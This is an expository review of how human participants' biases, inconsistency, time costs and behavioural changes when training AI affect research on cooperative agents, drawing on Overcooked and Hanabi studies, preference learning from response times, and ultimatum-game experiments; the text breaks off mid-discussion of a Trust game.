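# Biases and inconsistencies of human participants as a source of error in training cooperative AI

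## What people contribute to the training of cooperative agents

Cooperative AI is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to help individuals, whether people or machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave the field this scope and distinguished situations of pure common interest, where all sides gain or lose together, from mixed-motive situations, where trust and deception also become problems. A cooperative agent is an AI system that learns to reach good joint outcomes with partners, and the partners of most interest are human. One example is a self-driving car that has to interpret a police officer's wave. Another, which is much easier to study, is a program that controls the second cook in a kitchen video game.

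Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and by trial and error it finds the behaviour that collects the most reward over time (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment*). The agent's policy is the rule that maps states to actions. In cooperative reinforcement learning, the whole team usually shares one reward.

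An agent can go through this cycle without human participants. Researchers who want it to work with people recruit participants as demonstrators, as teachers or raters, as live training partners, or as test partners. Each role produces different data, and errors in that data affect different parts of training or evaluation.

### Four roles

A demonstrator performs the task while a computer records it. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to play a cooking game in pairs. The record of one game, called a trajectory, lists every state and the action each player took in it, without marking any action as good or bad. It reflects the players' skill, but also their pauses, their slips and the way that pair settled on sharing the work. It also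 depends on when the game was recorded. In the human-human study in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs had to build a shared strategy from scratch and scored better over successive episodes, so a pair's first and last games are rather different evidence of how people cooperate.

A teacher or rater watches the agent and reacts to what it does. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) classified the possible reactions in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, using a household robot as their running example. The owner can score an attempt (5 out of 10), compare two attempts, correct a movement, or state a rule, such as that the remote control always belongs on the armrest. They also count demonstrations as feedback, but demonstrations provide actions rather than judgements and contain different kinds of error. The data are labels on a single step, a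 stretch of behaviour or a whole episode. A learning algorithm usually fits a reward model to these labels to predict what feedback the person would give, and the agent then trains on the predictions. The research platform *CREW* (2024) has separate roles for acting and judging. A "Player" controls an agent directly, while a "Viewer" observes and sends feedback, for instance by moving a mouse over a window to give a continuous score.

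A live training partner plays alongside the agent while it is still learning. In *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues, 2020), a person and an agent tilted a tray mounted on a robot arm to roll a ball past a barrier and into a hole. The person controlled one axis of tilt and the agent the other, so neither could succeed alone. Five times a second, the system stored the ball's position, the tray's tilt, the agent's move and the reward. It captured the person's moves through their effect on the tilt.

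After 80 training rounds, seven participants played with their own agent and with four agents that other people had trained. Three of them did consistently well with their own agent but were mediocre and erratic with one of the others. Three weaker players did better with that same agent than with their own. The group was small, but the pattern fits the paper's interpretation that each agent had come to represent the person who trained it, including that person's bad habits. *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (2019), an earlier study with a similar setup, points to the difficulty of telling, when the team improves, how much the agent has learned and how much the person has adapted to it.

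A test partner plays with the agent after training has finished, and researchers record team scores, behavioural counts and the partner's opinions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 73 people played a short game with each of six agents in random order and rated each agent for qualities such as adaptability and frustration. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 participants played 60-second episodes, and the researchers also counted how often person and agent bumped into each other per delivery. A test partner's mistakes mislead the researchers who choose between agents, and so affect which training method other people adopt, but they don't change the agent itself.

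These roles can overlap. Testing agents with people is expensive, so researchers often substitute a human model, a program that predicts or imitates what a person would do. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, for example, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested agents for the card game Hanabi with bots that had learned from records of over 147,000 human games. The people whose play trained such a bot then help determine which agents are judged good. Carroll and colleagues randomly split their recordings in half and built a human model from each, one for training and one for testing. This guards against an agent that has merely memorised the quirks of its training model, but it can't reveal a habit that all the participants shared, because the habit is in both halves.

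### The Overcooked kitchen

Most experiments on this subject use the same game, Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Zhang and colleagues count over 700 papers that have since used it to study how agents cope with unfamiliar partners.

Two cooks move around a small kitchen drawn as a grid. They fetch onions from a dispenser, put three in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. This is a common-payoff game because all players receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. At every step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact" with the tile in front. The players can't occupy the same tile, a rule included in the instructions to participants in *CooT* (2025), and this causes much of the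 difficulty.

There are five standard kitchens. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks keep colliding. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to a different part of the job. Coordination Ring is a loop, and two cooks who go round it in opposite directions block each other. Forced Coordination puts a barrier between the cooks so that neither can serve a dish alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the central counter is more efficient than carrying them round it, but players tend not to see this at once.

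Carroll and colleagues describe a typical coordination failure in the Asymmetric Advantages layout. One pot holds a finished soup and another still needs an onion. The human is near the dishes and the finished soup, and the agent is near the unfilled pot. The fastest plan is for the human to turn round and add the onion while the agent delivers the soup, but the human will probably reach for a dish instead. An agent that assumes its partner is optimal expects the human to add the onion, so it also goes for a dish and nobody fetches the onion.

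The game may not be a good test of coordination in general. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately in each kitchen and then paired them with one another. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, agents scored an average of 163 with their own copies and 59 with other agents. The researchers then let training episodes start from positions that had come up when different agents played together, though each agent still trained only with itself. The average score with other agents rose to 140. Much of the apparent failure to coordinate was therefore a failure to deal with unfamiliar positions, so the researchers designed a second version of the game, in which only some players can see certain information, to test coordination itself. Their result also changes what counts as an error by a human partner, because they found that a person who leaves plates on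 several counters, which breaks no rule and may be sensible, can stop an agent that has every skill it needs to continue.

### Behaviour cloning, self-play and best response

Behaviour cloning builds a human model from demonstrations by training a program to give high probability to the action a person took in each recorded situation. In Overcooked, the program outputs six probabilities, one per action. The method doesn't represent the player's goals, so it copies a common hesitation as faithfully as a clever pass. It can also introduce new faults. The clones that Carroll and colleagues trained sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers had to add a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place.

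In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself, so it needs no human data. The weakness is that many cooperative tasks have several equally workable solutions, or conventions, and each succeeds only if both partners share it. For example, agents that learned Hanabi together used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, a convention no human partner would have understood straight away.

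Recent results show that self-play doesn't have to end this way. Chirra and colleagues gave language models the rules of several games and had them write a policy as a computer program, which they could revise only after watching it play with itself. On one kitchen from the second version of Overcooked, conventional self-play agents scored 172 with their own copies and 36 with agents from other training runs. Programs written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 198 and 191. So the problem seems to be less self-play itself than the lack of anything else to narrow down the choice of convention. However, these tests paired machines only with other machines, so they don't guarantee that a person would fit in.

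A best response is the policy that earns the most with a given partner or set of partners. To find one, Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to earn as many points as possible alongside a behaviour clone, which they treated as part of the environment. This agent did better with real people than the self-play agents did. However, a best response fits the partner it trained with, so the agent learns to rely on any error in the human model. The partner can also be a varied pool of programs. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) describes an agent trained as the best response to a population of self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them.

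A toy problem from Gessler and colleagues shows how much the choice of training partner matters. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Bob can tell which animal she saw from whether the number is odd or even. He wins 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Bobs trained in self-play learned only the bulbs that their own Alice tended to light, and they failed with a different Alice. A Bob trained as the best response to an Alice who pressed buttons at random had seen every bulb, and he guessed correctly with all of them. The erratic partner was more useful for training in this game, where the players need no convention because the bulb always identifies the animal, but that may not hold in other games.

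### Why a partner's mistake costs more than an opponent's

Programs that learned by self-play have beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft without training on the mistakes those experts make. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this worked because the games are competitive, and they illustrate the idea with two miniature games. In both, the agent first goes left or right, and then the human does.

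In the competitive game, the human wants to minimize the agent's reward. The agent calculates that going right will bring it 3, because a sensible opponent will then go left, and that going left would bring it less. It goes right, but the human mistakenly goes right too, and the agent receives 7.

In the cooperative game, both players try to maximize the same reward. The agent goes left, expecting the human to make the choice that gives them both a reward of 8. The human makes a mistake, and both receive 1, the worst result in the game.

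The asymmetry holds for other payoffs too. A competitive agent that plans for the worst picks the branch whose lowest payoff is highest, so it gets at least what it forecast (3 in this example), whatever its opponent does. A cooperative agent that trusts its partner picks the branch with the highest possible payoff, so it gets at most what it forecast (8 in this example), and any other reply from the partner can't improve on that.

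This is also why it helps to know how often people err. Suppose the partner takes the wrong turn with probability p. Going left then yields 8 − 7p on average. If going right guaranteed a reward of 5 (an invented figure), the agent should prefer it when p exceeded 3/7, or about 43%. An agent that assumes p is zero would never switch to going right, and one that misestimates p would switch at the wrong time. A competitive agent could use the same knowledge to win by more, but it can secure its 3 without knowing p.

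Both games end after two moves, but real tasks usually leave time to recover from a misunderstanding, so the loss from a single one may be small. Carroll and colleagues noticed that people in Cramped Room learned which route their agent kept taking and stayed out of its way. In such cases the person does the adapting, and judging the agent by the team score gives it credit for that.

### Bias and inconsistency

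More data will correct some of participants' errors but not others. A bias is an error in the same direction each time, as when raters score every game a few points too high. Inconsistency is variation in answers or actions in the same situation, whether from one person or between people. Metz and colleagues make the same distinction, listing "unbiasedness" and "precision" as separate qualities of good feedback. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, interviewed by Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, calls inconsistency "noise", by which he chiefly means differences between people who ought to reach the same judgement.

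Suppose that a quantity has a true value, that every answer is off by the same bias, and that each answer also has a random error of its own which averages zero. Researchers take the mean of n independent answers. The bias passes into the mean untouched, while the random errors partly cancel and leave a variance of one nth of the original. The average squared distance from the truth is therefore:

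mean squared error = bias² + variance/n

If people's answers have a bias of 5 points and a standard deviation of 20 (a variance of 400), the expected squared error of their average is 25 + 400/16 = 50 with 16 answers and 25 + 400/1,600 = 25.25 with 1,600. Collecting a hundred times as much data nearly eliminates the error from variance but does not reduce the error from bias. The typical error falls from about 7 points to about 5, and more answers from the same source cannot bring it below 5.

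The error falls this far only if the answers are independent. Suppose 100 of the 400 units of variance come from lasting differences in how strict or lenient people are, and 300 from each person's own inconsistency. If 1,600 people give one answer each, the error is 25.25, as before. If 16 people give 100 answers each, it is 25 + 100/16 + 300/1,600, or about 31.4. If one person gives all 1,600, it is about 125 on average, because extra answers from the same person don't cancel that person's bias. Variation between people therefore acts as a bias on any agent that learns from only one of them, as each agent in the tilting-tray experiment mostly did.

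The formula also applies only if there is one true value to estimate, which may be the case for a rating but not for a convention. If half the participants go clockwise round Coordination Ring and half go anticlockwise, both halves are right, and the average matches no participant's behaviour. A clone trained on all of them may give each direction a probability of one half, set off one way and then turn back. More recordings would only make the estimate of that probability more precise.

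Inconsistency is easier to measure than bias. Researchers can ask one person the same question twice, or ask several people, and measure how much the answers vary. As Kahneman points out, they don't need to know the correct answer to do this. Measuring bias requires an outside standard. Metz and colleagues suggest using a set of cases with known rewards. An experimenter can build such cases into a game, but they rarely exist when human judgement is the only source of the reward. Without such a standard, a team can repeat its questions and get answers that agree closely but are still off by 5 points.

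## The time cost of human participants

Averaging removes random error only if researchers can collect many independent answers. Before a new participant can give any, researchers have to find them, explain the task and let them practise. Participants then play at human speed, usually for pay, and in a two-player game, one may have to wait for the other.

### Where the time goes

For *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 people through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants, to catch moving targets alongside a computer agent. Each person received $5 for 25 minutes, for a total of 125 hours and $1,500 before any platform fees. Each person tried only two of the five agents. Five agents make ten pairs, so the 287 people who gave complete responses average about 29 per pair. If 29 people split evenly between two agents, the margin of error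 is about 18 percentage points either way.

The time required depends on the participant's role. Two demonstrators who play together have to be free at the same time, and if one leaves, the other's time is wasted too. About 4% of Mayer and colleagues' participants gave incomplete responses. If human pairs lost members at that rate, more than 8% of the pairs would fail. A rater can work alone from recordings but has to watch them first. An agent training with a live partner can't practise faster than the person plays, which limits how fast it learns.

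Whenever an agent changes, testing it with people again takes as long as it did the first time. Carroll and colleagues improved their training settings after their study with 60 people and updated the simulation results, but they didn't repeat the study. Their published scores with people therefore come from slightly different agents than their scores in simulation.

Live partners are especially hard to schedule. In *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment*, Chang, Jensen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could practise teamwork with a program instead of another person, using a version of Overcooked in which a waiter recommends dishes and a chef cooks them. Fourteen people first played ten games each to become experienced chefs, then had to return on another day to play with the waiters. Most waiters practised for 75 minutes, some with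 a human chef and some with a program, then played three test games with each of two human chefs. The whole session took up to 120 minutes. The researchers chose the chefs partly by availability, and people with that much free time may not play like everyone else.

The study had 52 volunteers, but its statistics imply test scores for only 33 waiters, or about eight for each of the four kinds of preparation. The scores showed no significant difference between the groups, even between waiters who had practised and those who had only read the instructions. With eight people per group, a standard test comparing two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about one and a half standard deviations. So the result is weak evidence that practice doesn't help. Chang and colleagues list the small sample as a possible reason for the lack of a significant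 difference, along with randomly generated scenarios and a video replay that waiters could watch in practice but not in the test.

### Human data and machine experience

For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues gathered about 16 games of humans playing together, or 18,000 time steps. They also trained agents in small populations, where the agents practise with one another and copies of the best replace the worst. Each of these agents needed between 5 and 11 million steps, depending on the kitchen. If we assume five steps a second for illustration, the human games would last one hour and each agent's training 278 to 611 hours.

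The human games don't have to match that total, because an agent can practise with a behaviour clone at computer speed. However, the clone used for training learned from only about eight games per kitchen, and the agent trained with it for much of its millions of steps. Any oddity in those games can therefore shape a large part of the agent's experience.

Because they had so little data, Carroll and colleagues gave the clone a hand-designed summary of the kitchen in 64 numbers, such as the relative position of the nearest onion. The summary covers only the current moment, so the clone can't learn how people change their play in response to what a partner did a minute ago, however many games the researchers add.

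Much larger collections exist for the card game Hanabi. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) obtained 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. They released only 3,079 of these games, about 2%, to encourage methods that need little human data. The released games contain roughly 192,000 moves. They trained human-like bots on the full collection and keep the bots on their own server as test partners. Anyone who enters the challenge gets 1,000 games with these bots, which would be slow and expensive to arrange with people.

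This collection is large but not representative. All the games follow the H-Group conventions, a set of strategies that players on the site share, and the released games average over 23 points out of a possible 25. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that players mix these strategies in different ways, so the games do vary in style. Even so, researchers would learn little about how a beginner plays from another 100,000 games from the same site. Some researchers train only with simulated partners, which avoids both the time needed to collect human data and the problem of which people are selected.

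### More people or more answers

A team with a fixed budget can recruit more people or ask each person more questions. A standard formula from survey statistics compares the two:

effective sample size = nm / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n is the number of people, m is the number of answers from each, and r is the correlation between two answers from the same person. The result is the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise average. It equals the total number of answers when r is 0 and falls to the number of people when r is 1. In the earlier example of strict and lenient raters, r was 100/400, or 0.25, so 100 answers from each of 16 people gave an average only as precise as about 62 independent answers would.

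Suppose r is 0.2 and a team wants 1,000 answers. If 20 people give 50 each, the answers are equivalent to 1,000/10.8, or about 93, independent answers. If 100 people give 10 each, they are equivalent to 1,000/2.8, or about 357.

The second plan takes longer because the team has to instruct five times as many people. At 10 minutes of instruction per person and 1 minute per answer, the first plan takes 1,200 minutes and the second takes 2,000. The second plan still yields 2.3 times as much per minute. The table also lists three other ways to spend about 1,200 minutes.

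| People | Answers each | Minutes | Worth in independent answers | Worth per 100 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,200 | 93 | 7.7 |
| 60 | 10 | 1,200 | 214 | 17.9 |
| 75 | 6 | 1,200 | 225 | 18.8 |
| 109 | 1 | 1,199 | 109 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 357 | 17.9 |

Asking each participant one question wastes almost as much time as asking fifty, because instruction then takes up nearly all the time. If instruction takes c minutes and an answer takes t minutes, the best number of answers per person is √(c(1 − r)/(rt)), which is about 6 here. Asking 10 is nearly as efficient. A task that needs 75 minutes of practice, as in Chang and colleagues' study, would justify about 17 one-minute answers per person.

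One person's answers can never be worth more than 1/r independent answers, or 5 when r is 0.2, however many questions that person answers. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) analyses 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later, about 141 choices each. If r were 0.2 for these choices, they would be worth about 476 independent answers, and asking the same people more questions could never raise the total above 490.

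The formula is for estimating an average over a population. A team that wants an agent to suit one person should put its questions to that person. The formula also does not account for any bias that all participants share, and it assumes that a person's fiftieth answer is as good as their first.

Fatigue could break that last assumption. Tired people may make more random mistakes, or they may fall back on a habit, such as always choosing the option on the left, which would add bias. Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues measured fatigue, and their designs would make it hard to spot. Carroll and colleagues' participants played the five kitchens in a fixed order, so any effect of tiredness or practice is hard to separate from the difficulty of the later kitchens. In Chang and colleagues' study, the waiters who had practised began the test after 75 minutes of play, while the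 others began it fresh, so tiredness could have hidden some of the benefit of practice.

### Choosing the question

Researchers can guess how a rater will compare a game in which the agent delivered ten soups with one in which it delivered none. Active querying means choosing questions whose answers will probably teach the learner more.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that has a limited amount of a person's time to find their favourite among several options. The learner offers two options at a time. In the paper's model, if the first option is worth u more to the person than the second, they choose it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2au)), where a measures the person's caution. A more cautious person answers more slowly but more consistently.

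The usual statistical measure of the information a choice gives about u is a²(1 − tanh²(au)), where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1. For a = 1, this is 1 when the options are equally good and 0.07 when u is 2. A choice between equally good options therefore gives about 14 times as much information as one where u is 2. It also takes about twice as long, so it gives about seven times as much information per unit of thinking time.

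That advantage depends on finding the close calls, and the learner can't tell in advance which questions those are. Li and colleagues' learner worked in phases, each time querying the person, estimating their preferences and discarding the weakest options. The researchers compared two rules for choosing questions. Both were designed to reduce the largest remaining uncertainty about the surviving options, but one also favoured close calls.

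The rule that favoured close calls did better for moderately strong preferences when the researchers told the learner the person's true preferences and counted every question equally, however long the answer took. The result reversed when the learner had to estimate the preferences and slower answers counted for more. Under those conditions, in simulations based on three sets of human choices, the rule picked the wrong favourite more often than the one that treated all questions alike. Every version tested chose its questions systematically, so the experiment doesn't show how much time active querying saves over asking at random.

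### Using response times

A choice shows which option a person prefers but not by how much. Li and colleagues estimated the strength from the time the person took, using a drift-diffusion model. In this model, evidence for the two options builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a threshold, a or −a, and the person then chooses. The larger the difference in value, the sooner this tends to happen. If the two choices count as 1 and −1, the averages are:

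average choice = tanh(au)

average decision time = a tanh(au)/u

Dividing the first by the second gives u/a, which ranks one person's options correctly even if a is unknown. For example, with a = 1, a person with u = 2 chooses the better option 98.2% of the time, and a person with u = 3 chooses it 99.8% of the time. Twenty answers would rarely be enough to tell the two people apart. But their average decision times are 0.48 and 0.33 in the model's units, so the second person takes almost a third less time.

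In Li and colleagues' simulations, a learner that used both choices and response times made fewer errors than one that used choices alone, on all three data sets. The gain came mainly from questions on which people had strong preferences. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to each real participant, including 42 people who had chosen between food gambles, and generated answers from the fitted models. The method was therefore tested only on simulated people who behaved as it assumed.

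Li and colleagues' learner chose its own questions, but many teams must use comparisons that somebody else picked. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the idea to such data. Their method needs the average decision time for each question, which it has to estimate when each question has only one answer. They designed the training objective so that small errors in this estimate largely cancel out. For simple reward functions, they proved that the error grows exponentially with preference strength when the method uses choices alone, but much more slowly when it also uses response times. Their analysis assumes that all participants share one reward function.

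When people's preferences differ, choices alone can point to the wrong option. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B with a strength of 1, and 40% prefer B with a strength of 3. The average preference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, in favour of B. But with a = 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 53% of the time, because the second group's stronger preference hardly changes its choices. Collecting more choices would only make the 53% estimate more precise. Response times reveal the difference in strength, because the second group decides in less than half the time the first group takes.

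Echenique and colleagues proved that choices and response times together can recover the average preference even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports a related result: choices alone are not always enough to adapt to a new person, but adding response times solves this problem. When Echenique and colleagues tested their method on the choices about money, response times brought a small improvement. The direction of the estimate from choices alone stayed about 6.5 degrees away from a target they had computed person by person, while the estimate with response times came within about 3.6 degrees after 5,000 choices.

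Their proof assumes that everyone is equally cautious, which is doubtful. When Li and colleagues fitted their model to the participants who gambled for food, the caution parameter *a* ranged from 0.7 to 2.5. At those extremes, a cautious person with a strong preference can take longer to choose than a hasty person with no preference, so a method that assumes equal caution would misestimate the strength of both people's preferences.

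*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) avoids this problem by comparing response times only within the same person. It ranks each person's answers from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger differences in value for the faster ones. In tests with simulated people, it matched the standard method using 61% to 83% of the data.

The method performed poorly when Kaufmann and colleagues applied it to real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 paid raters compared texts. They suspect that the recorded times were too long to be informative, because raters also had to grade the texts on several qualities and justify their choices. Cooperative games would raise similar difficulties, since a rater's response time would include watching the play, and a player may pause only because the partner is in the way.

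Agreement between raters was a better sign of strength. When the method ranked comparisons by how many of the four raters agreed, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 3 percentage points, and it matched the standard method with about 30% fewer comparisons. But each comparison needs four answers, so a team that would otherwise pay for one answer per comparison would need 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 times as many answers to use this signal.

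## How people behave differently when they train or play with an AI

People may answer differently because an AI will learn from their answers, or because their partner is a machine. If many participants shift in the same direction, the result is a bias. The calculations so far leave out this effect because they assume that each participant's answers are fixed.

In 2016 Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter to learn from conversations. Users deliberately taught it racist and antisemitic language, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) recall this extreme case and ask whether people in a controlled experiment also change their behaviour when they know an AI is learning from them.

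### Rejecting money to train an AI

The researchers used the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money should accept any offer above zero, but real responders often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total. Because a responder who rejects an offer gives up a known amount, researchers can use the game to measure how much money people will give up over fairness.

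In the first experiment, the researchers told 110 people that their choices would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session. They told 103 controls nothing about training. Everyone played 24 rounds as the responder, half with an AI as proposer and half with another participant. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted those of $3 or less as unfair. In every round, the first group saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" as a reminder.

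The people training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the controls did (t = 2.62, p = 0.01) but treated fair offers no differently (t = −0.55, p = 0.58). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training instructions had no effect. The effect of the instructions depended on whether the offer was fair (F(1, 211) = 8.97, p = 0.003).

The shift is real but modest. The t value and the group sizes imply a standardised difference of about 0.36, so the group averages differed by about a third of the standard deviation among people. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen trainer would be stricter than a randomly chosen control about 60% of the time.

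Rejecting unfair offers also cost participants little. The researchers drew one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it. If each offer came up equally often, a person who rejected every unfair offer gave up an expected 5 cents, on top of base pay of about 85 cents. The bonus in the follow-up session was to be 15%, so an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2 could earn the same person 45 cents more. Rejecting unfair offers might therefore have been a sensible way to earn more later.

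To test this, Treiman and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 107 people trained an AI that only other participants would meet. Another 127 trained an AI for themselves, as before, and 101 served as controls. The table shows how each training group differed from its controls, with positive numbers where the trainers rejected more. The standardised differences were calculated from the t values and group sizes.

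| Who would meet the AI | Unfair offers | Standardised difference | Fair offers | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant (experiment 1) | t = 2.62, p = 0.01 | 0.36 | t = −0.55, p = 0.58 | −0.08 |
| The participant (experiment 2) | t = 4.67, p < 0.001 | 0.62 | t = 3.55, p < 0.001 | 0.47 |
| Only other people (experiment 2) | t = 4.99, p < 0.001 | 0.69 | t = 2.08, p = 0.04 | 0.29 |

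People who trained the AI for others rejected unfair offers about as often as people who trained it for themselves (t = −0.39, p = 0.69). A wish to get better offers later can't explain why people training it for others rejected them. The effect on unfair offers was larger than in the first experiment (0.62 versus 0.36), but with groups of this size the difference could easily be due to chance.

The difference on fair offers was new, and it came from offers of $4, which controls accepted more often than either training group did. All groups treated offers of $5 and $6 alike. The trainers seem to have raised the minimum offer they would accept, and in the second experiment that minimum was close to an even split.

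Treiman and colleagues suggest that people might train an AI fairly for strangers in the hope that strangers are doing the same for them. But TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, describes a further version in which participants were told that nobody in the study would encounter the AI, and says the results were remarkably similar. If so, the rejections could not have been an exchange of favours or have benefited anyone in the study.

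### Behaviour that outlasts the training

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments with the same game, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. In all five, people changed their behaviour to train the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit from the training.

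People who feel watched may behave better for that reason alone, so the webcam icon shown to people training the AI could have influenced their choices. GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that the researchers removed the icon for one group of trainers, who still gave up money to make the AI fairer. This rules out the icon as the cause, but not a feeling of being observed, because the participants still knew that a system was recording their choices to learn from them.

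The researchers also invited participants back two or three days later and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one in the first session kept rejecting unfair offers as they had before. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, but the first session took only about five minutes, so other explanations are possible. Participants may have remembered their earlier choices and wanted to be consistent, or the first session may have changed their minds about what offers they should accept.

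Whatever the cause, the bias is harder to notice because it persists, so a person who answers the same question again will show the same shift. Researchers also can't get a clean baseline by telling trainers that the training is over and measuring them again. They need to measure people before mentioning training, or measure different people who haven't been told about it.

### Intuition or calculation

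In these experiments the AI was learning to make offers, so rejecting one could at least teach it to be more generous. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants again decided whether to accept offers, but some of them were training an AI to respond to offers rather than make them. In a follow-up session, that AI would respond to offers from the participants themselves or from other people.

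Trainers have different incentives when they can later play against the AI they trained. If the AI learns to accept $1 out of $10, its trainer can come back, offer it $1 and keep $9. If it learns to reject anything below $4, the trainer can keep at most $6. A trainer who wants money should accept every offer in the first session, both for the payment itself and to produce an AI that is easy to exploit.

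Across three experiments, participants rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition, driven by social norms, than on deliberation aimed at personal gain. The result is good evidence against calculated self-interest but weaker evidence that people weren't deliberating, since a person could decide after careful thought that AI systems ought to refuse bad deals, and reject the offer for that reason. Another measure, such as asking people for their reasons, would be needed to distinguish a quick reaction from a considered principle. The researchers did not ask about motives in the 2024 experiments, and Kool told WashU that participants might not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

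### Consent and who ends up in the data

Outside the laboratory, people usually learn about AI training from a consent notice. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) tested three ways such a notice might change the data: the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, people may behave differently just because they know training is happening, or the change may depend on whether they read the details.

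The first of two experiments varied whether participants could opt into AI training and whether they could read about how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most opted in, and most chose not to read. Those who opted in without reading played much like people who knew nothing about any training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In the second experiment, participants spent about as long reading a detailed notice as a brief one, and the two notices changed their behaviour in similar ways.

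People chose whether to read the information, so those who read it may have differed from the others to begin with. For example, people who are curious about how their data is used may also dislike a bad deal. In the 2023 experiments, however, the researchers randomly assigned people to the training groups and made sure they knew about the training, and those people changed their behavior. Together, the studies make it plausible that the information itself has an effect, at least among people who take it in.

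A dataset therefore mixes people who read the notice with people who don't. Suppose (these figures are invented) that 20% of participants read it and reject 70% of unfair offers, while the rest reject 50%. An agent trained on everybody would learn a rejection rate of 54%, which describes neither group. The average shift would be small compared with the 2023 experiments, where a reminder appeared in every round. But it would come entirely from a minority, and the size of that minority could change whenever somebody redesigned the notice.

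Refusal creates a separate bias, whose size is easy to calculate. If a fraction p of people consent, then:

selection bias = (1 − p) × (average among those who consent − average among those who refuse)

If 80% of people consent, and the consenters reject unfair offers 10 percentage points less often than the others would have, the data understate the population's rejection rate by 2 points. If only 30% consent, the same difference understates it by 7 points. In *Opting In?*, the high rate of consent and the ordinary behaviour of those who didn't read suggest that selection caused little bias. That may not hold where more people object.

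Some people object to their data being used to train AI. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, describes a "reluctant data contributor" who would withdraw from AI training if they knew about it and had the choice. One interviewee had given informed consent but found no way to take it back. In *AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data*, a study of contributors to the photography site Unsplash, Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues (2024) point out that creators may also respond by restricting access to existing works, changing what they make next or no longer making anything.

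Privacy worries could change who appears in the data without changing how those people play. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, found that users avoided personalised AI when they were unsure whether their data would leak, but the threat of a leak did not affect how people later bargained with algorithms.

### Cooperating with a machine

Participants may also respond differently to an AI partner than to a human one. In the 2023 experiments, Treiman and colleagues gave participants offers from both AI and human proposers and found no clear difference in acceptance in either the first experiment (F(1, 211) = 1.82, p = 0.18) or the second (F(1, 331) = 0.011, p = 0.91). Several larger studies of other games, however, have found that people treat machines worse than they treat humans.

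Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, used two games in which personal and joint interests conflict. In one, the Trust game, the first player can either end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with none for the first player.

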